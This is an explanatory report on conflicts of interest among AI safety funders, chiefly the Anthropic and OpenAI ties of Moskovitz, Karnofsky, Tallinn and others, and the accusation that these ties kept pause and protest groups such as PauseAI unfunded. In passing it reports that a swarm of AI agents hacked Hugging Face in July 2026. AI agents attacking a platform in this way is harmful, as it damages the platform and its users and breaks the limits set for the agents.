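# Conflicts of interest and AI safety funders' reluctance to back protest against AI companies

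## The funders, the protest groups and the companies

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropy pays for much of it, and a handful of donors supply most of that money. Since 2023, protest groups in the field have picketed AI companies and called on them or governments to halt development of the most capable systems, a demand known as pause advocacy. The large donors have given these groups little. Several of the donors and their staff have financial, family or career ties to two of the companies the protesters target: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded and which makes the Claude models. Critics say these ties explain why the groups have received so little. Funders reply that they judged protest on its merits, or that other donors were better suited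 to fund it.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces both the philanthropy and the companies to a small community of researchers and donors who had worried about AI since the early 2000s. From about 2015 a more optimistic view spread in that community, that engineers could make AI safe step by step if they worked closely with industry. Campos and Schiff name three people as examples of this outlook. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI and later started Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky built the AI programme at what became the field's main grantmaker, and Paul Christiano also led OpenAI's safety team, then left to found a research non-profit. Public campaigning came only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The preference for working with companies is therefore older than Anthropic, so nobody's stake in Anthropic can have created it, though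 such a stake could have helped to keep it in place.

### How the money moves

The largest stream starts with Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched in 2011. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, and it has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy did the staff work. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, began funding AI safety in 2015, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The new name was meant to set it apart from Good Ventures as it took on more donors, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explained in March 2026. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a news publication on AI.)

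A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving investigates a proposal and recommends it, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund it. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Staff also initiate projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker described how the team identifies a gap in the field, recruits a founder and helps the new project start. The examples included a credible scorecard of AI companies and better technology for monitoring what AI models do. The grants therefore reflect what staff set out to find as well as the proposals they received.

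If Good Ventures declines a proposal, Coefficient Giving can offer it to the more than 20 other donors it advises. But in its 2024 *Request for proposals* for AI governance projects, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these donors, taken together, did not act on most of its recommendations. A protest group could therefore fail to get a grant because staff ranked it too low, because Good Ventures did not want to fund it, or because no other donor picked it up, and outsiders could not tell which.

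Good Ventures does not fund some promising work. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy gave some conservative policy groups as an example, and claimed that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. That estimate should be discounted somewhat, because it comes from an adviser's pitch to new clients. A year earlier, a recommender for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), had written in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in* that Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work. He guessed that organisations in the neglected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and he estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's latest round.

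Coefficient Giving acknowledged in an October 2025 post that it has "a concentrated share" of the field, but gave no percentage. The SFF recommender put Good Ventures above half in late 2024. For 2025, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026, lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving out of roughly $554 million across the funders it covers, or about 72 per cent. Using Coefficient Giving's own lower figure for that year, $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, the share is still near 70 per cent. The digest's forecasts for 2026 put it at about 56 per cent, because other funders expect to grow faster.

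The total used to calculate this share is uncertain, though. In 2024 Open Philanthropy estimated that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic AI risk was probably under $200 million a year, and it committed $168 million itself that year. In its 2025 post, it estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times the AI safety total for 2024, which implies a field of $450–750 million and a share well below half. The larger total presumably includes work that the smaller one leaves out. For a group seeking money specifically to avert catastrophe, the best available estimate of the share seems to be about 70 per cent in 2025.

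The bulletin lists other funders a protest group might approach. The list's compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | How it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Staff recommend, mostly to Good Ventures |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
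| SFF | $35M | $30M | Temporary recommenders choose in yearly rounds |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Swiss non-profit; AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | not given | Pools donors' money for urgent gaps |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Individual "regrantors" decide independently, in public |
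| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | not given | Small grants of $5,000 to $200,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |

SFF matters more to this subject than its size suggests. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind, but other people choose the grants. They are often members of the AI safety community who spend a month or two looking into applicants and then allocate millions of dollars, according to one of them in a comment on the May 2026 recruiting post. SFF made 89 grants in 2025. Its 2024 round gave out more than $19 million, above an initial target of $5–15 million, and still left gaps. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Money made partly from AI companies can evidently pay for efforts to restrain them, so investors'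 wish to protect their investments can't fully explain what they fund.

Individual donors can move quickly and back projects too small or too new for a large foundation. Some hold stock in the AI companies. One reader replied to the SFF recommender's post that it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate sooner.

### The protest groups

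Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name came from an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants a halt to what it calls "dangerous frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems. It held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and has since grown into an international network of local chapters. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) recounts its history.

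PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. It has the same aim and relies on lawful means such as permitted demonstrations and meetings with members of Congress. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid any association with extreme views. PauseAI explicitly rejects violence and law-breaking.

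The split happened because Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who had both taken part in PauseAI, wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they started Stop AI, which wants to end AI development rather than pause it. Stop AI protested at OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In early December 2025 he went to jail, accused of violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

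Stop AI accepts illegal protest but professes nonviolence. In November 2025, OpenAI told headquarters staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Kirchner disappeared after a dispute in which he allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader and reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence. It still protests at company headquarters in San Francisco.

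Pull the Plug, a newer British group, belongs to the same wave of street protest.

Because the groups differ, a funder's reason to avoid one may not apply to another. A foundation could sensibly refuse to finance blockades and arrests, but that is not a reason to refuse a group that expelled two members for proposing them.

### Conflict of interest and access

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway a judgement that should serve another purpose, even if the judgement is not swayed. A judge who owns shares in the defendant has a conflict even if she rules correctly, and the usual remedy is recusal, or withdrawing from the decision. Proof that a funder has a tie to Anthropic is therefore proof of a conflict, but not proof that the tie changed any grant.

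Arguments about AI safety funders often treat four different interests as one. The plainest is a financial stake, where someone owns shares in a company, directly or through a fund, and gains if its value rises. Another is a family tie. A grantmaker whose spouse works at an AI company may own no shares herself but still have reason to want the company to do well. Recusal can deal with both reasonably well, provided that the recused person does not also set the strategy that colleagues apply.

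A career interest is harder to see, since it may be no more than a job someone hopes to have in three years. Such interests also extend well beyond the grantmakers. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list fellowships that lead to careers in AI companies among the work they support. Open Philanthropy has also proudly cited a training programme whose alumni reportedly go on to work in AI safety and security 80 per cent of the time, some of them at AI companies. If much of a field works for the companies or hopes to, picketing them can harm people's careers and social standing, and disclosure forms don't record that risk.

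Much of the work Coefficient Giving funds depends on access to AI companies, which means being able to talk to, advise, evaluate or work inside them. Outside researchers need a company's permission to test a model before its release, and people who help write its safety policies need it to listen. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still finances, was one of two key organisations OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A funder might reasonably fear that paying for a picket outside OpenAI would make such invitations less likely.

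Avoiding an action for that reason is access protection, and it need not be corrupt. Unlike shares, which enrich their owner, access can serve the funder's mission, and a donor may sincerely believe that one good evaluation prevents more harm than many protests. But access also brings status, inside information and influence over a fast-growing industry, which people enjoy for their own sake. The person making the decision may be unable to tell which of these motives is driving it.

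### Backlash risk

The usual argument for caution is backlash risk, the chance that protest turns the public, policymakers or companies against AI safety work as a whole, and it involves no company ties. The danger became concrete in April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Reporters found that the 20-year-old suspect had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him, none with an explicit call to violence. Elmore still had to answer questions about the attack when she arrived in Washington for a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of extinction radicalises anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology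 extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping campaigners for regulation together with people who want to destroy technology by force. Sociologists call a militant group's influence on how moderates are received the radical flank effect. The militants may discredit the moderates, or make them look reasonable and win them a hearing they would not otherwise get. A funder that expects militants to discredit moderates will keep its distance from protest, and it could be acting in good faith and still be mistaken.

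The risk of backlash would be enough to explain some refusals even if funders had no ties to Anthropic. Elmore thinks other motives also played a part, and has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund PauseAI US to serve Anthropic's interests. Assessing this requires looking at the funders' ties to the company, their stated reasons and the record of who funded what.

### Events from 2023

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a pause.
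- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht.
- 2024: Reichstadter and Kirchner start Stop AI after their break with PauseAI.
- Late 2024: an SFF recommender reports that Good Ventures has stopped funding several categories of AI safety work.
- October 2025: Open Philanthropy appeals for more donors to enter the field.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving, and OpenAI's headquarters staff shelter in place.
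- February 2026: Anthropic completes a funding round at a $380 billion valuation and lets staff sell up to $6 billion in shares, according to Transformer.
- March 2026: Stop AI joins a "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco.
- April 2026: an attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home in the week of PauseAI US's demonstration on Capitol Hill.
- July 2026: AI agents hack Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls in Redwood Research.
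- August 2026: Coefficient Giving commits $352 million to AI safety in a single month, more than it had committed in the whole of 2025.

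## What ties funders to Anthropic and OpenAI

The oldest of these ties is a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017 for OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

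Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the decision to fund OpenAI. Staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and wrote that the case for the grant depended on it. They thought a close relationship with a leading developer would teach them about the field, lend legitimacy to safety work and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Staff also thought that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

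This argument for access predates both PauseAI and Anthropic, but personal ties were involved from the start. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It credited its technical advisers with much of the judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations most worth getting close to, but did not specify which advisers. It also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations, but a reader in 2017 still had good reason to discount the recommendation a little.

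The grant bought no shares, so Good Ventures had nothing to gain financially from OpenAI's success, but it may have had a reputation to defend. Critics argue that the grant helped build a company they now consider dangerous, and Karnofsky has acknowledged, in an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. Participants in the discussion thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* disagreed about how much the money mattered. One, who had reread messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky, concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm a little sooner, and saw effectively no chance that it would have failed to start. Another replied that starting up was the easy part, and that the money might have kept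 OpenAI going until it was impressive enough to win $1 billion from Microsoft.

A funder in that position might dislike paying people to picket OpenAI, because it would look like admitting a mistake. It might equally want to make amends. The board seat was no longer a direct influence when Meindertsma founded PauseAI, since Karnofsky had left the board about two years earlier, in 2021.

### Karnofsky's marriage and his job at Anthropic

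Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She and her brother left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with five others. Karnofsky has said publicly that he has a financial interest in both companies through her, but he declined to give the amount, saying readers didn't need it to put his statements in context. He has also admitted leaving her OpenAI shares out of a post that should have mentioned them, and he corrected the post.

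Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made part of this interest measurable. Daniela Amodei had 241,408,940 ordinary shares on 30 September, including some options and stock awards, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which drew on the company's amended prospectus. At the offer price of $83 they come to about $20 billion, close to the figure Varghese (2026) gave for each founder in *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?* At the first day's closing price of $97.17, which Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, they come to about $23.5 billion. The size of her OpenAI holding is not public.

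She has pledged 80 per cent of the Anthropic shares to charity. Karnofsky said the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI equity. The fifth she has not pledged is worth $4 billion or more.

Karnofsky has given three reasons why the couple kept the shares. The decision is his wife's, the shares carried voting rights that mattered for the company's governance, and he would still be married to its president if she sold them all. The point about votes is probably weaker now, because the seven founders control the company through a separate entity. It holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use that share, so Daniela Amodei could apparently sell ordinary shares and keep that vote. His point about the marriage is sound, but it suggests that the conflict would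 remain unless he were kept out of the relevant decisions.

Karnofsky may have influenced Open Philanthropy's thinking about AI for a period after the first protests, but outsiders cannot know whether this affected any protest group's application. He ran the organisation in 2017, but according to Smith, Alexander Berger became chief executive in 2023, the year PauseAI began. When Karnofsky later took a role in AI policy, he said that it would give him no authority over grants and that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions. The remark implies that some ambiguity had existed.

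Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hire a month later in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. Anthropic had not announced it, but Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed the hire when asked. He became a member of the technical staff under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its most powerful models. According to Transformer, he then led the development of the version published in February 2026.

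Karnofsky appears to have cut his ties to the funder, with one possible exception. In mid-2025, Wikipedia's article on Open Philanthropy still listed him with Moskovitz, Tuna, Berger and the investor Divesh Makan, apparently as the board. Volunteers maintain such lists, and this one may have been out of date. If it was accurate, an Anthropic employee was helping to govern the largest funder in the field while PauseAI US was looking for money. A board member would not normally handle a single small grant, but boards do shape strategy.

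A compulsory halt to the most advanced AI development would very probably reduce the value of Anthropic shares. Karnofsky denies that this financial interest has swayed him. He has said that the world would pause if it were up to him, and he warns people not to infer his opinions from his marriage.

### Moskovitz's investments

Dustin Moskovitz has money in Anthropic, and he and Cari Tuna have the final say over the largest budget in AI safety. Nobody else in this report clearly had both the investment and that authority throughout the period when protest groups were seeking funds.

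Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, according to a mid-2023 CNBC interview reprinted by Newsio, which gives no amount. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reported that he and his wife had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. She did not say when they moved it, and it is unclear whether they held more. Sites that compile billionaires' wealth only estimate his total stake. The prospectus does not settle the matter because, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, it names only Amazon and Alphabet as large holders and omits investors with less than 5 per cent who were not selling.

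The date of the transfer matters because Anthropic's value rose so fast. Singh lists the valuation at each funding round in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. If the $500 million reflected the price of early 2025, when investors valued the company at a little over $60 billion, the same shares would have been worth roughly $10 billion at the first day's close. If it reflected the $183 billion valuation of late 2025, they would have been worth about $3.5 billion. Both figures ignore dilution from the shares Anthropic issued in between, so the true values are lower. Even so, if the vehicle kept its shares, a modest holding probably grew into one of the couple's larger assets. Coacci put Moskovitz's own fortune at $10 billion and the amount he and Tuna had placed in their foundation at another $10 billion.

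Moskovitz gave up any personal profit on the shares by giving them to a non-profit, but a philanthropic motive remains. The non-profit would have more to give away if Anthropic did well, and less if development halted. A donor can sincerely count having less to give as a loss to the causes he cares about, so he may find this conflict harder to notice in himself than greed.

Moskovitz's connections to OpenAI are looser. Sam Altman invested in 2016 in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and ran until 2025. In 2023 Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI, and Moskovitz thought Asana might spend $5 million or more on OpenAI's technology the following year. He and Altman had also both invested in the nuclear fusion company Helion. Moskovitz was open about these ties, telling stock analysts, evidently as a selling point, that Asana was "just personally deeply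 connected to the AI labs that are leading the way". Altman's stake in Asana gives Moskovitz no share in OpenAI's profits, so his ties to OpenAI are mostly a matter of friendship and business convenience.

He also owned $4.6 billion of stock in Meta, which builds AI models too. That was far more than the only reported figure for his Anthropic stake. An investor trying to protect his portfolio from a pause in 2023 would have worried about Meta first, so critics who focus on Anthropic may be focusing on the wrong shares. However, Meta earns most of its money from advertising and would suffer much less from a halt than Anthropic would.

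Moskovitz did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told CNBC that he most wanted safety evaluations of new models before their release, and that this would take regulation, which suggests he wanted some restraint on AI companies. But mandatory testing would cost Anthropic much less than a halt, so his stated views could reflect either sincere moderation or a shareholder's concern about AI risk combined with his financial interest.

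### Tallinn and the other early investors

Jaan Tallinn's position is similar on paper. Singh reports that he led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million at a valuation of $461 million. He was still an investor when the company listed. Neither his share of that first round nor the size of his present stake is public. At the close of its first day of trading, the company was worth about 2,750 times its 2021 valuation, so even a small investment from that year would now be worth a fortune despite heavy dilution.

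Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. He was then a large donor to AI safety through FTX's charitable fund. FTX collapsed later that year, and its stake in Anthropic went to repay its customers. None of the protest groups existed yet, so his money can't have influenced any decision about protest. His case is still informative because he, Moskovitz and Tallinn all gave heavily to AI safety and backed Anthropic within about a year of each other. Singh attributes much of the company's early money to individuals, including investors who liked its emphasis on safety and came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good per dollar.

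These donors bought shares in Anthropic partly because they already believed that a careful company at the front of the field would make AI safer. People who believe that are likely to be unsympathetic to protests against the company, whether or not they own shares in it. When a shareholder declines to fund a protest, the earlier belief may explain both the shares and the refusal. The shares could still do harm later by giving the donor a financial reason to keep the belief if the evidence turns against it.

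Divesh Makan, the investor who appeared beside Karnofsky in Wikipedia's list, founded the investment firm Iconiq, which passed up an early chance to invest in Anthropic and then led a $13 billion round in late 2025. Asianet Newsable values its stake at about $17 billion, and Singh calls it the firm's largest investment. If Makan stayed on Open Philanthropy's board through that autumn, a director of the main AI safety funder had a very large commercial interest in the company that PauseAI US accused the funder of serving. That is far from certain, and nothing suggests that he took part in any decision about protest. But his is the only investment discussed here that had no charitable origin, so it would be worth critics' time to establish when he served on the board.

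The OpenAI Foundation, a newer funder, owns a large stake in OpenAI, which gives it the strongest financial reason of any funder to refuse to back protest against the company. It is open about the source of its money.

### People who changed employers

Besides Karnofsky's move, the most notable one between a funder and either company or its affiliates is Jacob Trefethen's. Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had hired Trefethen, his colleague, to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease. The foundation is a grantmaker, and Trefethen's new subject has little to do with whether anyone should halt AI development, so his move is almost no evidence about funders' attitudes to protest. Two cases are too few to show that grantmakers and AI companies routinely swap staff.

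In the same conversation, Berger rejected the idea that his organisation had become the "Anthropic Foundation" and said he did not think it had "the same personal stakes" as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be true of his staff, but it is harder to reconcile with the holdings of Coefficient Giving's main donor. Smith's article also describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic executives, and Anthropic's staff may soon become large donors to it.

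### Disclosure and recusal

Open Philanthropy's account of its OpenAI grant, published in March 2017, contains the fullest disclosure of any tie in this history. That August, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including staff relationships in its public grant write-ups and removed most of the older disclosures from its website. From then on, staff disclosed relationships internally by default. Privacy is an obvious reason for such a change, since the relationships included who lived with whom. But outsiders lost sight of them four years before Anthropic existed, and so before the most valuable conflicts arose.

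Open Philanthropy's own policy documents the retreat from publication, but the evidence on recusal is less certain. A reader who compared the policy with other foundations' rules wrote that Open Philanthropy did not require employees with a conflict to recuse themselves, and that it weighed conflicts internally before making a grant. That reader was summarising an older version of the policy, and Coefficient Giving may well have different rules today.

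Even the fuller disclosure of early 2017 would not have helped a protest group, because Open Philanthropy attached its disclosures to the grants it recommended. Holly Elmore's complaint is about money that PauseAI US did not receive, and a refusal produces no public write-up in which anyone could declare an interest. To answer her, a funder would have to record who handled the application and what interests they declared, then show the record to someone outside the organization.

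Recusal is also harder for donors than for their staff. A grantmaker whose husband works at Anthropic can pass an application to a colleague, but Moskovitz has nobody to pass it to because the money is his. The closest he could come is to delegate the choice, as Tallinn does at SFF, according to a recommender's public account. Delegating keeps Tallinn away from individual applications, though his published priorities may still guide the choice. How well it protects against conflicts of interest also depends on whether the people choosing have stakes in AI companies or close friends who work there.

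The evidence for Karnofsky's safeguards is mostly his own account, and no outside check of it is publicly known. He said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing his conflict if he thought someone might not know of it, and that his later role carried no power over grants. Both statements are plausible, and he has been more open about his interests than the 2017 policy required of anyone.

The table covers each tie in turn. The last column gives the direction in which the interest would push.

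| Tie | Date and size | Source | Publicly disclosed? | Say over protest grants | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, with Karnofsky's board seat | 2017–2021; $30M | Open Philanthropy | Yes, at the time | None through the seat, which he had left | Against protest at OpenAI, unless regret reversed it |
| Amodei and Christiano as advisers and Karnofsky's housemates | 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yes, at the time | None known | Towards access to OpenAI |
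| Karnofsky's interest through Daniela Amodei | Anthropic shares worth about $20B at listing; OpenAI amount unknown | Financial Express | Yes, by Karnofsky; share count in the prospectus | Unclear at first; later none, by his account | Against a halt |
| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | Since January 2025 | Mathews and Goldman | On LinkedIn, then confirmed to reporters | None from the job; board role at the funder unconfirmed | Against protest at Anthropic |
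| Moskovitz's Anthropic stake | Since 2021; $500M reportedly moved to a non-profit; total unknown | Coacci | Through the press | Yes, through Good Ventures | Against a halt; no personal profit on the part he gave away |
| Moskovitz's links to Altman and OpenAI | From 2016; possible $5M a year in Asana spending | Newsio | Yes, by Moskovitz | Yes, through Good Ventures | Weakly against protest at OpenAI |
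| Tallinn's Anthropic stake | Since 2021; led a $124M round; present size unknown | Singh | Through the press | Indirect; others choose SFF's grants | Against a halt, though he favours limits on AI |
| Makan's firm Iconiq in Anthropic | From late 2025; about $17B | Asianet Newsable | Through the press | Unconfirmed board role | Against a halt |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | Large; exact value not given here | *AI safety funder bulletin* | Yes | Yes, over its own grants | Strongly against protest at OpenAI |
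| Trefethen's move to the OpenAI Foundation | By September 2026 | Smith | Yes, by Berger | None known | Little either way |

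## The accusation that these ties kept protest unfunded

Holly Elmore says that Open Philanthropy lied to her. By her account, its staff gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for declining to explore a pause as a policy or a campaign goal, and she now believes they did so because they "serve Anthropic's interests". She made the accusation about two years later in a post addressed to effective altruists, a group she had once considered herself part of, and added that many of them had followed Open Philanthropy's lead.

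### Elmore's account of the talks

Elmore described the talks most fully in 2026 to the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She had worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose main client, she said, was Open Philanthropy. She therefore knew that the usual first step was a conversation about a possible new cause, and she had done this before on other people's behalf. This time the objections made no sense to her, because Open Philanthropy readily paid for "shallow looks" at many other causes, some of them bizarre.

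That contrast is probably the best part of her case. She recalls 2023 polls in which most American adults favoured a six-month pause, and she saw nobody else working on this opportunity. A shallow study would have cost Open Philanthropy little and committed it to nothing. A funder could reasonably decline to pay for a campaign for fear of backlash, but that fear is a much weaker reason not to study the idea. Staff may already have considered the question and seen no need for a study.

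Elmore inferred the motive later. She noticed that Open Philanthropy's technical safety work had largely gone into recruiting and training researchers, many of whom ended up in industry. She said 80,000 Hours, a closely related careers organisation, recommended jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. She also heard that people at Open Philanthropy privately called Anthropic "our player". She did not tell Shapira who had heard them say this, so it is hearsay, and the phrase could be anything from an expression of loyalty to a rough description of which company listened to them.

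Some of her supporting claims are wrong or overstated. She told Shapira that Moskovitz gave $500 million or $700 million to start Anthropic, but the company's entire first round, led by Tallinn, raised $124 million. She may have been thinking of the $500 million stake that Moskovitz later moved to a non-profit. She also said that Open Philanthropy's big AI safety initiatives "are all technical safety", but it has made grants for AI governance too. These errors don't undermine her first-hand account of what staff told her in 2023, but they are a reason to check the parts of her story that she pieced together afterwards.

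In November 2025, Open Philanthropy researcher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic gave Elmore a new example of such ties. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith acknowledged a risk that the equity would distort his incentives and mentioned that he already held AI-related stocks. He hoped to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. One reader asked why he would take equity at all when his job might require him to judge whether further training was safe. Elmore called him a "Sellout" on social media and dismissed his post as "grade A cope", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an article introducing an interview with her. The writer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, who had written that companies like Anthropic might well destroy humanity's future, but began to wonder whether that was too forgiving.

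Carlsmith's move is a third case, after Karnofsky's and Trefethen's, and he did work on AI risk. But as a researcher, he had no obvious say over whether PauseAI US got money.

### The claim that safety grants favour Anthropic

Other critics focus on the grants Open Philanthropy did make. One of them, who works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, publicly asked what Open Philanthropy had done that suggested any plan other than helping Anthropic win the race. Someone replied by listing Redwood Research, MATS itself, a New York University research group under Sam Bowman, Palisade Research and dozens more.

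The critic went through the list. Many MATS scholars go to Anthropic, and Bowman now works there. Palisade's most influential project, BadLlama, squarely targeted Meta, and its warnings about misuse tend to favour Anthropic because Anthropic appears to be the most open company on that subject. The critic was unsure about Redwood. (It was OpenAI that called Redwood in after the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which is some evidence against the theory.)

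The critic accepted that Open Philanthropy funds real safety work, but said that most safety projects help Anthropic more than its rivals, whether or not that is a good thing. Trained researchers need jobs, and a company that advertises its caution will attract more of them. Rules that require careful testing cost the least for a company that already does it.

But the pattern is weak evidence of motive. The critic wanted an example that could not plausibly be part of a strategy to get Anthropic to transformative AI first, and hardly any safety grant could meet that standard. A funder that wanted AI to be safer and had no interest in Anthropic's success would make much the same grants.

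Pause advocacy is one of the few causes a safety funder could support that run against Anthropic's interests, because a general halt would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. An outsider trying to judge whether a funder's ties to Anthropic affect its grants can therefore learn more from a refusal to fund pause advocacy than from any number of grants to safety researchers. But it is still a single refusal, and a funder could have several reasons for it.

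A similar worry has come from outside the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy paid for the Horizon fellowship, which places people in congressional offices and federal agencies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. His objection applies wherever there is a conflict of interest, even if nobody shows that a particular fellow favoured Anthropic.

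### Calls to sell the shares

Some critics want donors to sell their AI investments. One compared AI safety donors who hold such stock to climate donors who invest in oil companies. The critic mocked the donor who would favour a pause "if I thought it was possible", and if his Anthropic shares could first rise tenfold again. The critic did not think holding the shares in a charitable fund would be enough, because the donor would still want the companies to do well, as with Moskovitz's non-profit stake.

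One participant in the discussion calculated what a donor could lose by selling AI stock. Suppose AI companies grow from 5 per cent of the stock market to 50 per cent as the technology transforms the economy. Their shares would beat the market about tenfold, and everything else would fall to roughly half of its former share. A donor who had sold all AI stock would end up with about a twentieth of what he could have had, in the scenario where AI safety most needs money. The critic answered that much of this gain might arrive only months before a catastrophe, too late to spend. Which of them is right depends mostly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, and the participant who made the calculation still felt uneasy about holding the shares.

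Tallinn has similarly defended his own policy, which he describes as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He said that his giving rises with his wealth and that the world needs it more if AI advances quickly. A critic told him that investing in a company looks like endorsing it and makes it socially harder to speak out against it later. Tallinn acknowledged that the appearance of approval had made him hesitate before investing, but he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

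Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, is a small counterexample to the idea that shareholders cannot support a halt. He told Elmore that he owns AI stocks such as Google, and she answered that it was "morally corrupting to be invested in the bad future". But Google has other businesses and would survive a halt much more easily than Anthropic, so his holding is only a weak test of that idea.

### The argument in steps

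Put together, and without the anger, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. Open Philanthropy's main donor and its co-founder had financial or family ties to Anthropic.
2. A halt to AI development would hurt Anthropic, so the ties gave them a reason to dislike a campaign for one.
3. Open Philanthropy declined to support such a campaign.
4. The reasons it gave were weak.
5. The ties therefore explain the refusal.

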